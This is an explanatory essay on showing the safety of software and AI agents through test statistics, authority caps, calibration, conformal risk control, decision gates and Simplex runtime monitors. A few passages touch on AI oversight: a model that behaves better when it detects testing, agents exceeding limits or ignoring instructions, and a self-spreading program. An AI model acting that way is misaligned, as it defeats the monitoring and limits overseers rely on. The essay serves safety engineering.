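Fixing faults as they appear does not lower the failure rate enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli used, the failure rate of one program fell from 98% per input to less than 0.1% as testers removed bugs. Extending that trend to the required rate would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Frequent faults show up first, so the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from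 some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking how long a system will keep working. For someone with no prior opinion about the system, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours after *t* hours without failure is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After a thousand hours without failure, the system has a 50% chance of running for another thousand, but only a 0.1% chance of running for another million.

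Airliners need failure rates this low. A system that fails catastrophically once in a billion hours still has about a 10% chance of doing so somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

Both papers concern what testing can prove before release. Neither denies that very reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini give telephone exchanges as an example, but the evidence of their reliability came from years of use in many places. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in a billion takes a lifetime of testing, compared with an afternoon for 1 in 1,000.

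Driverless cars fall between these extremes. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they have a lower death rate. It assumes a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, and requires 95% confidence in the result.

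| Event counted | To show a rate no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | To show a rate 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles, or 12.5 years | 11 billion miles, or 500 years |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles, or 2 months | 161 million miles, or 7.3 years |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles, or 1 month | 65 million miles, or 3 years |

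The 275 million miles come from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. The distances in the right-hand column are much larger because some deaths will occur even if the cars are safer, and the test has to distinguish two similar rates.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before selling rides to the public. Larger fleets can now drive the smaller distances, and Waymo's cars passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025. Most of the evidence about deaths still comes from carrying passengers, which exposes them to the risk being studied.

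### Adding other evidence

The rule of three does not use anything known before the test. Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray dye that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of serious reactions. But the old dye caused them in 0.15% of patients, and a doctor might reasonably be 95% sure that the new one causes them in less than 0.75%. Starting from that belief, the 95% bound falls to 0.11%. Most of this improvement comes from the assumption that the new dye resembles the old one. The bound still depends on the choice of prior if the doctor claims no prior knowledge, because priors that statisticians call "noninformative"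 give bounds from nearly zero to 1.8% on the same data.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a more cautious method to driverless cars. An assessor states only a few beliefs, such as how confident they are that the failure rate is below a certain level. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

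Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before testing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. With this method, the assessor needs about 830 clean trials to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, instead of the 3,000 required by the rule of three. An assessor who starts only 50% confident needs about 3,270, so a prior this weak doesn't reduce the testing needed. The method places the remaining doubt at a failure rate just above 1 in 1,000, where it is hardest to rule out by testing.

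The 90% therefore needs a good justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulations, or on checks of a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car. A developer's past successes are weaker evidence than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a method that has worked on all of *n* earlier projects a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of working on the next. Ten successes out of ten leave an 8% chance of failure, even if the projects were alike.

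Simulation can produce trials much faster than real use. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million. For a system that makes one decision a day, simulation would cut Butler and Finelli's million years to 1.3 years if each decision took a tenth of a second to test. However, a bound from simulation applies only to the simulated world. If no simulated pedestrian steps out from behind a van, even ten billion simulated miles don't test how the car handles one who does.

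Another way to save time is to concentrate tests on dangerous cases. Suppose 1 in 1,000 cases in real use is dangerous, and the system passes 3,000 tests drawn only from those. Its failure rate on dangerous cases is then below 0.1%, so they add less than 1 in a million to the overall failure rate. Random testing would take three million trials to show the same bound. The shortcut assumes the tester knows how common dangerous cases are. If they actually make up 1% of cases, the bound is ten times higher. The shortcut also needs separate evidence that ordinary cases are safe, and it misses any danger the tester didn't think of.

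Releasing a system gradually can also provide evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with limited use and extends it as safe operation accumulates. An agent that pays refunds might have a limit of $20 at first and $200 later. But thousands of correct $20 refunds are weak evidence about $200 refunds if the larger ones attract more fraud.

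A bound can also be the wrong number to use in a decision. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule-of-three bound as the false-alarm rate, but 5.3% using the average rate from a prior based on expert advice. Using a high false-alarm rate seemed cautious but made the danger look smaller. Similarly, a designer of security software who uses the highest likely false-alarm rate will make the software too slow to act on real attacks.

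### What breaks the bound

All of these methods assume that the system will meet the same mix of cases in use as in testing. Kaur shows that without some link between the two mixes, a test with no failures places no limit on failures in use, because they may all occur in a kind of case that the test barely included. Kaur also compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. The real requests were a sample of ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks.

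Even a long record can provide little evidence about rare situations. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Waymo recall in December 2025 over software that could make its cars pass stopped school buses. A car drives very few of its miles near stopped school buses, so even a very low overall crash rate would provide little evidence of how the car behaves around them.

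*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that test results count only for the version tested, so software updates make the error rate harder to bound. If an agent handles 1,000 cases a week and its developer updates it every week, the count starts again each time and the bound never falls below 0.3%. The count restarts even after a small fix because, as Littlewood and Strigini warn, there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. Zhao and colleagues offer a less strict approach in which the assessor states how the new version's failure rate probably relates to the old one's, so that some of the earlier evidence still counts.

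An attacker can invalidate an error bound based on random tests. If one message in a million would trick an agent into paying a false claim, random tests will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds that message can send it repeatedly, raising the failure rate to nearly 100%.

Testing how a system handles attackers' inputs requires people who try to break it. In Kaur's invented example, an expert campaign would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts. The campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert tried, because each attempt built on the last. The evidence is weaker if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

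Identical copies can also invalidate the bound. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent for a day without a failure. If the copies fail independently, that is 1,000 trials, and the bound is 0.3% per copy per day. But if one bad update or unusual event would make them all fail together, the day counts as a single trial, and the bound is 95%. Real systems lie between these two cases. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers assessors who doubt that one mile of driving is independent of the next, and finds that consecutive failures require more testing than the same number spread out.

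Shared failures also increase the number of failures on the worst day. If each of 1,000 copies has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, the company should expect an average of one failure a day, whether failures are independent or shared. If the copies fail independently, ten or more failures in a day would be extremely rare. If they always fail together, all 1,000 will fail on the same day about once every three years on average.

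Using different programs helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. If an AI agent and its permission checker each make a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 cases, both will make one in the same case once in a million cases only if their mistakes are independent. If the same cases are hard for both, both could make one as often as once in 1,000 cases.

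### Limiting the loss directly

An authority limit, a fixed cap on what a system may do without approval, bounds the loss without any estimate of the error rate. Suppose an AI agent may pay refunds of up to $200 each, at a rate of up to 500 an hour, and the shop's staff notice any fault and stop the agent within 30 minutes. One fault can then cost at most

$200 × 500 × ½ = $50,000.

This holds even if every refund is wrong, the software changed yesterday, or an attacker is choosing the inputs.

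A tested error rate gives a separate bound on the expected loss. Running around the clock at its limit, the agent pays 12,000 refunds a day. If 3,000 trials without an error have shown that its error rate is below 0.1%, it should make fewer than 12 errors a day on average, costing less than $2,400. The shop can use that figure to decide whether the agent is worth running, but it must also be able to absorb a $50,000 loss in a bad half-hour. If the error rate turns out to be 5%, the daily estimate is 50 times too low, but the $50,000 limit still holds.

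If the payment system applies the limit by clock hour, a faulty agent could pay 500 refunds just before two o'clock and 500 just after, losing $200,000 within minutes. To keep the loss to $50,000, the system must allow no more than 250 refunds in any 30-minute period. If the shop runs ten copies of the agent, each with its own limit, a shared fault could cost $500,000, so the limit should apply to the account they all pay from.

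The payment system should also enforce the limit by refusing the 251st refund. Instructing the agent to stop at 250 isn't enough, because the fault may be that it ignores its instructions. Dai and colleagues point out more generally that prompts are not enforceable constraints.

The weakest assumption is that staff notice any fault within 30 minutes. They would probably notice if every refund were wrong, but a fault that affects 1% of refunds produces only five bad payments an hour. At $200 each, those would cost $720,000 over 30 days, far more than if every refund were wrong for 30 minutes. A cap on total refunds per day or month limits this slower loss even if nobody notices the fault. However, on an unusually busy day the cap will also block genuine refunds until a person raises it.

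Such caps matter most for fast systems. In 2012, Knight Capital's trading software lost hundreds of millions of dollars in less than an hour.

### Harm that a cap does not contain

The refund calculation works because each action has a maximum cost and the losses stop when the agent stops. If the same agent can send email, it might send a customer's medical or financial records to a stranger. An hourly limit would not prevent this, because one message is enough. Nobody can set a maximum on the harm or take the message back.

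Harm that spreads is worse still, because stopping the agent doesn't stop it. Suppose a coding agent releases a program that copies itself to other computers, and the number of copies doubles every ten minutes. If staff shut down the agent after 30 minutes, when there are eight copies, but don't contain the program, there could be nearly 17 million copies four hours after the release. Limiting the agent to one release an hour wouldn't prevent this, because one release is enough to start the spread.

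For such actions, the useful limit is on what the agent is able to do. A refund agent can work without access to medical records, and a coding agent can test its programs on a machine that isn't connected to others. Dai and colleagues therefore distinguish the range of actions a system can take from its authority to commit to them.

Sometimes the dangerous action is the whole purpose of the system. Limiting a defibrillator to zero shocks would prevent it from shocking a healthy heart but make it useless, and a limit of one would still allow such a shock. Its designers therefore have to rely on evidence about how often it is wrong.

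## Whether a system's own confidence can set the threshold

The thresholds in decision theory apply to true probabilities, but a program has only its own estimates. It can use these instead if they are calibrated, meaning that answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If answers given 95% confidence are right only 88% of the time, the program will decide on its own cases that it should have sent to a person.

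### Measuring calibration

Suppose an AI agent judges whether refund claims are genuine and states its confidence in each answer. The shop compares the answers with the truth for 1,000 past claims, 100 at each of ten confidence levels. In each row, the last two columns show what happens if the agent decides every claim in that row and the rows above it, and a person reviews the rest. The figures are invented.

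| Stated confidence | Right answers out of 100 | Gap in points | Share of claims decided | Error rate among those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97 | 2 | 10% | 3.0% |
| 95% | 88 | 7 | 20% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 82 | 8 | 30% | 11.0% |
| 85% | 76 | 9 | 40% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 71 | 9 | 50% | 17.2% |
| 75% | 67 | 8 | 60% | 19.8% |
| 70% | 63 | 7 | 70% | 22.3% |
| 65% | 59 | 6 | 80% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 56 | 4 | 90% | 26.8% |
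| 55% | 52 | 3 | 100% | 28.9% |

The agent is overconfident in every row. The earlier 95% threshold assumed that an error costs 20 times as much as a review. At that ratio, a calibrated agent's five errors on the 100 claims in the 95% row would cost as much as reviewing all 100, but this agent's 12 errors cost as much as 240 reviews. The cutoff on stated confidence therefore has to rise above 95%, so that the agent decides only the claims in the top row without review. Its three errors there cost as much as 60 reviews. An underconfident agent would need a lower cutoff, because otherwise people would spend time reviewing claims that it would have judged correctly.

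The simplest repair is recalibration, which replaces each stated confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level, so that 95% becomes 88%. The claims stay in the same order of confidence, so recalibration doesn't make the agent any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, groups cases by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by the number of cases in each. Here it is 6.3 points. The result depends on how the tester groups the cases, and a confidence score can have a low error and still be useless. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that a constant estimate can be perfectly calibrated. If the agent gave every claim 71.1% confidence, which is its overall accuracy, the error would be zero,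 but the shop couldn't tell which claims to review.

AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and both poor calibration and poor ranking raise the score.

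### Language models' stated confidence

On single questions, some language models state their confidence about as well as a person. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both had a Brier score of 0.103, and the one human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random with 25% confidence each time. A threshold that works for one model may therefore fail when a developer switches to another model.

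A model's confidence can be much less accurate on harder tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. After they removed those already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average estimate of its chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. Selection probably explains some of the gap, because a list of problems that the model rated highly will include many that it overrated.

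The model's confidence ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714, although the model solved only nine problems, too few to measure the ranking precisely. It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or above, and only five of the other 70. A mathematician with little time could sensibly have started with those 17, but should not have expected most of them to be solved.

An agent that works in many steps needs to estimate how likely the whole task is to succeed, and it can't do this by multiplying its confidence in each step. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time, and the agent rates each at 50%. If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds. Multiplying the two estimates gives 25% in both cases.

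Lin and colleagues also tested agents on simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps, asking them at each step how likely they were to succeed. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, underestimated its chances by an average of 12 points over the first ten steps and overestimated them by 42 points over the last ten. Runs that last that long usually fail, and a forecast based only on the number of steps taken was more accurate than the model's own. When the model made its first wrong move, its stated confidence in that move averaged 86%, but only 10% of those runs succeeded.

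A single recalibration for all steps can miss this drift. On a question-answering task with another model, it cut the overall calibration error from 12.5 points to 2.8 but left the overconfidence late in the run almost unchanged. A designer should therefore measure calibration separately for early and late steps, although few test runs may last long enough to provide data on the late steps.

Overconfidence also appears in stronger models on practical tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that three coding agents succeeded on 22% to 35% of their tasks but overestimated their chances both before starting and after finishing. Training may help. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training a small model's confidence at each step against the final outcome raised its AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three simulated environments.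 The trained confidence score predicted from the first step which tasks the agent would fail, but it distinguished less well between good and bad attempts at the same task. It is therefore more useful for handing over a task at the start than for stopping a failing attempt.

### Deciding only the cases above a cutoff

In selective prediction, the system decides only the cases where its confidence is above a cutoff and leaves the rest to reviewers. The last two columns of the refund table show the refund agent's risk–coverage curve, which gives the error rate at each share of cases decided. Lowering the cutoff from 99% to 90% triples the share of claims that the agent decides, but raises its error rate from 3% to 11%. If staff can review only 700 of every 1,000 claims, the agent must decide the other 300, and the shop has to accept the 11% error rate, hire more staff or find a better agent.

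A cutoff chosen from such a curve can look safer than it is, because a tester who tries many cutoffs will find some that did well by luck. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) corrected for this in tests of an image classifier that was right on 92.9% of its test images. The study combined five confidence measures, 21 cutoffs and three sets of labelled images of different sizes to make 315 rules. It calculated an upper bound on each rule's error rate, with 95% confidence that all 315 bounds held at once, and accepted a rule only if its bound was at most 5%.

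With 1,000 labelled images, the best measure let the classifier decide 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those decisions were wrong. The observed rate was well below the 5% target because the bound allows for chance variation in the labelled sample. With only 250 labelled images, two of the five measures had no cutoff that met the target. One of these two combined three signals, including how far an image lay from typical images of its class. Even with more data, it did no better than simpler measures. These results come from one classifier and one set of images.

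### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses held-out cases to set a cutoff that guarantees a limit on the average loss. The method works even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, because it uses them only to rank cases. The shop could use it to ensure that, on average, no more than 2% of all refund claims end in a wrong decision that nobody reviews.

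1. The shop sets aside *n* claims with known answers that played no part in building the agent. Here *n* is the 1,000 claims in the table.
2. It chooses a loss with a known maximum *B*. The loss here is 1 if the agent decides a claim alone and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise, so *B* is 1. A stricter cutoff must never increase the loss on any claim.
3. It calculates the average loss at each cutoff. With a cutoff of 99%, the agent makes 3 unreviewed errors in 1,000 claims. At 95% it makes 15, and at 90% it makes 33.
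4. It adds one imaginary claim with the largest possible loss, which gives (*n* × average loss + *B*) ÷ (*n* + 1). The results are 4/1,001, or 0.4%, at the 99% cutoff, 1.6% at 95% and 3.4% at 90%.
5. It chooses the loosest cutoff whose result is within the target. That is 95%, so the agent decides 20% of claims.

The imaginary claim stands for the next real one, whose answer nobody knows yet. If the next claim comes from the same source as the held-out ones, each of the 1,001 claims was equally likely to come last, so the next claim's expected loss equals the average over all of them. Step 4 assumes the worst about the next claim, so the chosen cutoff is at least as strict as the one the shop would choose if it knew all 1,001 answers. Since a stricter cutoff can't increase the loss, the expected loss on the next claim is at most 2%.

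The guarantee holds on average, over all the sets of held-out claims the shop might have drawn and over new claims like them, so one unlucky set can produce a cutoff that is too loose. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on finding polyps in medical images, with a 10% limit on the average share of polyp area missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

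The guarantee also applies only to the overall error rate, not to each claim or kind of claim. If 5% of claims are in a foreign currency and the agent wrongly decides a fifth of them, those errors add only one percentage point to the overall rate, which could still be below 2%.

The 2% is also a share of all claims, including those that people review. The agent decides 200 of the held-out claims and gets 15 wrong, so the error rate of its automatic decisions is 7.5%, nearly four times as high. To limit that rate, the shop needs a bound like Gogulapati's, because the method requires a loss that never rises as the cutoff gets stricter. The error rate among decided claims can rise if the stricter cutoff excludes mostly right answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the limit can fail badly when the loss can rise. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee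 to such losses, but its strength depends on how much adding or removing one case changes the result.

With fewer than 49 held-out claims, no cutoff can meet the 2% target, even if the agent makes no errors, so the shop has to review every claim. A 0.1% target requires at least 999 held-out claims. This is about a third of the 3,000 error-free trials that the rule of three requires, because a limit on the average is a weaker guarantee than a bound that holds with 95% confidence.

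*CORA* (2026) applies the method to AI agents that operate mobile phones, to limit the expected rate of harmful actions. The proof assumes that every order of the cases is equally likely. This is doubtful for the steps of a single task, because each step depends on earlier ones. Treating each whole task as one case, with a loss of 1 if any step did harm, would fit the assumption better but need many more test runs.

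### A test on court cases

Saka tested selective prediction on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The program had to predict from the facts of each case whether the Court had found at least one violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Saka split the cases at random 200 times, using half to set the cutoffs and half to test them.

With a 95% accuracy target, the program decided 14% of cases automatically, got 96.8% of those right, and left the other 86% of cases for people to read. About 0.5% of all cases received a wrong decision that nobody reviewed. An untuned version decided 29% of cases automatically with 85.9% accuracy, and 3.8% of all cases received a wrong, unreviewed decision.

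The 96.8% is less impressive than it sounds. The Court found a violation in 89.8% of the cases, so a program that always predicted a violation would have been right that often. For the rarer outcome, no violation, the error rate exceeded its limit in 46% of the splits, because each split contained too few such cases to set a reliable cutoff. Saka, who works for a legal AI company, reports both problems. The 1,000-case test used a simple program that scored facts by their words, and language models scored only a balanced sample of 200 cases.

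On that sample, Saka examined a popular proposal to combine several mathematical methods of handling uncertainty. The combination ranked cases no better than Claude Opus 4.8 did alone, and it raised the expected calibration error from 16 points to 46. One method started from the 89.8% base rate and multiplied the odds for each fact, so it counted any fact scored below 89.8% as evidence against a violation. In one case where the Court had found a violation, Claude gave nine facts scores between 56% and 97% and put the overall probability of a violation at 70%, while multiplying the odds gave 12%.

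A plain average of the scores kept the calibration error at 16 points. Recalibrating the combined score removed almost all of its error, though Saka fitted and checked that correction on the same cases. The combination caught 87% of would-be errors, compared with 69% for Claude alone, but it did so by sending far more cases to people. Saka's figures imply that about 22% of the combination's own decisions were wrong, compared with 14% for Claude alone.

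Recalibration therefore helped more than combining methods. But the tuned version also used separate cutoffs for the two outcomes and dropped one of the combined methods, so the study doesn't show how much of the 96.8% came from recalibration.

### When conditions change

A cutoff can fail even if the model and the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) examines a related method, in which a model gives a set of answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. The study changed only the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, and the precision of the model's stored numbers. On a difficult set of questions, the answer sets from eight small models contained the right answer an average of 90.2% of the time when the settings were the same in calibration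 and use, but only 63.9% when they differed. An operator who lowers the precision to save memory should recalculate the cutoff.

Changes in the cases can make a system act too readily or not readily enough. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a system that sorts users' requests. In the evaluation pool, 6.25% of requests were outside the system's scope. When that share rose to 30%, only 75.3% of the predictions the system accepted were right. Giving more weight to the held-out requests that had become more common restored this to 93.5%, but the system could then handle only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting doesn't help if the requests look the same but their right answers have changed.

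*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) took cutoffs from one set of scans and applied them to another, where the system referred 83.7% of the scans to radiologists. It recommended against a biopsy for six of 614 images, none of them cancerous. That is a safe result if radiologists are available, but a system with nobody to ask would have had to use its fallback for all of the referred scans.

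A confidence cutoff cannot catch errors that the system makes with high confidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that interpret satellite images, found that degrading the test images caused confident errors on about 10% of them. Finding such errors requires evidence from outside the model, such as a second sensor or a person checking a random sample of confident decisions.

Keeping the error rate well below its limit can help when the data changes slightly. *CARE* (2026) checks medical summaries for omissions and aims to keep its error rate below 15%. When its developers reused cutoffs from one set of documents on another, the error rate stayed within the target in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other. The rate had room to rise because the original cutoffs had kept it well below 15%. That margin also made the system flag more than necessary, and nobody can say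 in advance how large a margin the next change will require.

### One score or separate conditions

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) objects to letting any single number authorise a high-risk action. If a system adds up several risk scores, low scores on some can hide a high one on another. In one software vendor's example, the system multiplies three risk probabilities by weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, adds the results, and blocks a message if the total reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for a password scores only 0.38 if the other risks are absent, so it gets through.

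Zabolotnii proposes separate conditions, called gates, which must all hold before the system acts. An agent preparing a medication order, for instance, would need an up-to-date medication list and a qualified clinician able to review the order in time. If a gate fails, or if the system can't determine whether it holds, the agent must try again, ask a person or stop. Low confidence can reduce what the agent may do, but the agent must pass every gate however confident it is.

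Zabolotnii tested the idea on 174 invented file changes by a coding agent. Half of them (87) were harmful or needed review, such as changes that hid a password or switched off a test. The vendor's weighted sum let through 80 of the 87. The gates let through seven at first, and none after Zabolotnii improved the detectors using the same cases. But a weighted sum with better settings matched the gates on every case.

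Zabolotnii proves that, for detectors that give only yes or no, the two rules agree if the blocking threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any single alarm is then enough to block the action. With a higher threshold, an action that sets off only the detector with the smallest weight gets through. To prevent this, the vendor's threshold would have had to be 0.25 or lower. The disagreement is therefore over whether a good result on one measure may make up for a bad one on another, and a sum can be set up to prevent that.

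Neither the gates nor the weighted sum can catch a bad change that no detector flags. When an AI model from another company wrote 124 new cases without seeing the detectors, the gates and the best weighted sum each let through 35 of the 79 bad changes. Of the 62 bad changes within the detectors' stated scope, the gates missed 16. Zabolotnii calls the work a study of mechanisms on invented cases, which does not show that these are the right gates or that they make a real system safer. Zabolotnii also acknowledges that blocking by default can do harm, for example by delaying medical care.

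The main reply to the objection is that gates still need thresholds. A password detector gives a probability, and somebody has to decide whether 85%, 50% or 10% should fail the gate. Zabolotnii accepts that engineers must still choose and test these limits, which again requires calibration and held-out cases, now for every gate. Wrongful refusals also add up. If five gates each independently block 2% of sound actions, together they block almost 10%.

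Treating an unknown result as a failure also has the same problem as denial by default. If the ransomware defense program must confirm a computer's owner in the company's inventory before isolating it, an attack that disables the inventory stops the program from isolating the computer.

Separate conditions work best for requirements that nothing should offset, such as a payment limit or permission to open an account, but they work badly for several weak signs of the same danger. Suppose 0.1% of computers are under attack, and each of three independent signs multiplies the odds of an attack by five. One sign raises the probability to only 0.5%, below the program's 3.8% threshold for isolating a computer when no one is available to review the decision, but all three together raise it to 11%. If the program checked each sign separately against the threshold, it would miss the attack. It can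 instead combine the signs into one probability and require that probability to reach the threshold, with a fixed limit on how many computers it may isolate in an hour as a separate condition.

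## What the system does when it should not decide

Designers have to choose in advance what an automated system will do when it should not decide, because it still has to do something. For example, a security program may find another suspicious computer after reaching its hourly limit on isolating them, or mud may cover a driverless car's cameras.

### Choosing a fallback

Engineers list the ways in which the normal decision can fail, then ask which state would do the least harm in each case. They can count only the states that the system can still reach, since the failure may have removed some of the options. For a driverless car, part of the list might be:

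| What fails | What the car can still do | Least harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Mud covers one camera | Steer, brake and see with its other sensors | Slow down and leave the highway at the next exit |
| The main computer stops | Follow a short path stored in a backup computer | Stop on the shoulder if the path reaches it, otherwise in the lane |
| The car cannot identify an object ahead | Drive normally | Slow down to gain time for a better view |
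| The link to remote staff drops | Drive normally, but not ask for help | Continue, avoiding places where it often needs help |

The least harmful response can change within seconds, as it does when an aircraft passes V1 during takeoff. According to Inagaki, even the engine fire bell may then not sound until the aircraft reaches a certain height, such as 400 feet.

A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane in the air has to keep flying. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples of fallbacks, which are circling in clear airspace for aeroplanes and an orbit that avoids other craft for spacecraft. Circling uses fuel, so an aeroplane can only do it for a limited time and still needs a way to land. A pacemaker can't stop either, but it could switch to a fixed pulse rate instead of adjusting the rate to the patient's activity.

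Systems that must keep working are more expensive to make safe because they need spare equipment that can take over. A car also needs some of this equipment, because if it fails on a railway crossing, it has to keep moving for a few more seconds before it can stop safely.

### Runtime assurance

A fallback is useful only if the system can still reach it. Runtime assurance lets a complex controller act while a simpler mechanism keeps the fallback reachable. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a monitor checks the complex controller and switches control to a simple backup when necessary. *Certified Control* (2021) explains that engineers build the backup with conservative methods, while the complex controller can use neural networks and other technology that is hard to verify.

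The monitor has to act before the system breaks a safety rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the car in its recoverable states, the ones from which the backup can still keep it safe.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one way to do this:

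1. The complex controller proposes an action for the next interval, which might be a tenth of a second.
2. The monitor calculates what state that action would leave the system in.
3. It then works out what would happen if the backup took over from there.
4. If the system would stay safe throughout, the monitor allows the action.
5. If not, the backup takes over immediately.

The backup can always recover at step 5 because the monitor checked one interval earlier that the backup could recover from the present state. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, whatever the complex controller proposes.

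This is valuable for AI systems that change often. An update restarts the count of error-free trials for the complex controller, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again. They also warn that the safety mechanism is no substitute for having some confidence in the complex controller. It adds cost and parts that can fail, so a designer should leave it out if a simple controller can do the whole job.

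In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use large AI models to interpret scenes and plan. They also want each AI component to report "unknown" when its uncertainty is too high or its operating assumptions fail, so that it doesn't pass a guess to the rest of the system as fact.

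The backup doesn't have to be simple if the monitor also checks its plans. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that such checks can replace verifying the backup in advance, provided the monitor is correct. If the backup fails to produce a safe new plan, the system follows the last plan that passed. In a case study of groups of F-16s, neural networks prevented collisions despite occasionally giving unsafe commands.

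### When a car has to start braking

A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *a* stops after *v*/*a* seconds. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so it covers a distance of

*v*² ÷ 2*a*.

A car travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) and braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in 400 ÷ 12, or about 33 metres. It also travels 20 metres for every second before the brakes act. Suppose an automatic system needs 0.3 seconds to react and a person needs 1.5 seconds.

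| Who brakes | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic system | 6 metres | 33 metres | 39 metres |
| Person | 30 metres | 33 metres | 63 metres |

Once the car is within 63 metres of an obstacle, handing control to the driver is no longer a safe fallback, because a person can't stop the car in time. The automatic system still can until the car is 39 metres away, which takes another 1.2 seconds. If the system gave up at that point, the driver would begin braking 9 metres from the obstacle and hit it at about 61 km/h.

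The monitor also needs a margin for what the complex controller might do before the brakes act. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method that shrinks the set of recoverable states by the most the system could change in one time step. Suppose the monitor checks the car every tenth of a second, and the car might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared until the brakes act. In the 0.4 seconds before they act, the car could travel 8.2 metres and reach 21.2 metres per second. It would then need another 37.5 metres to stop, so the switching point moves from 39 metres to 46.

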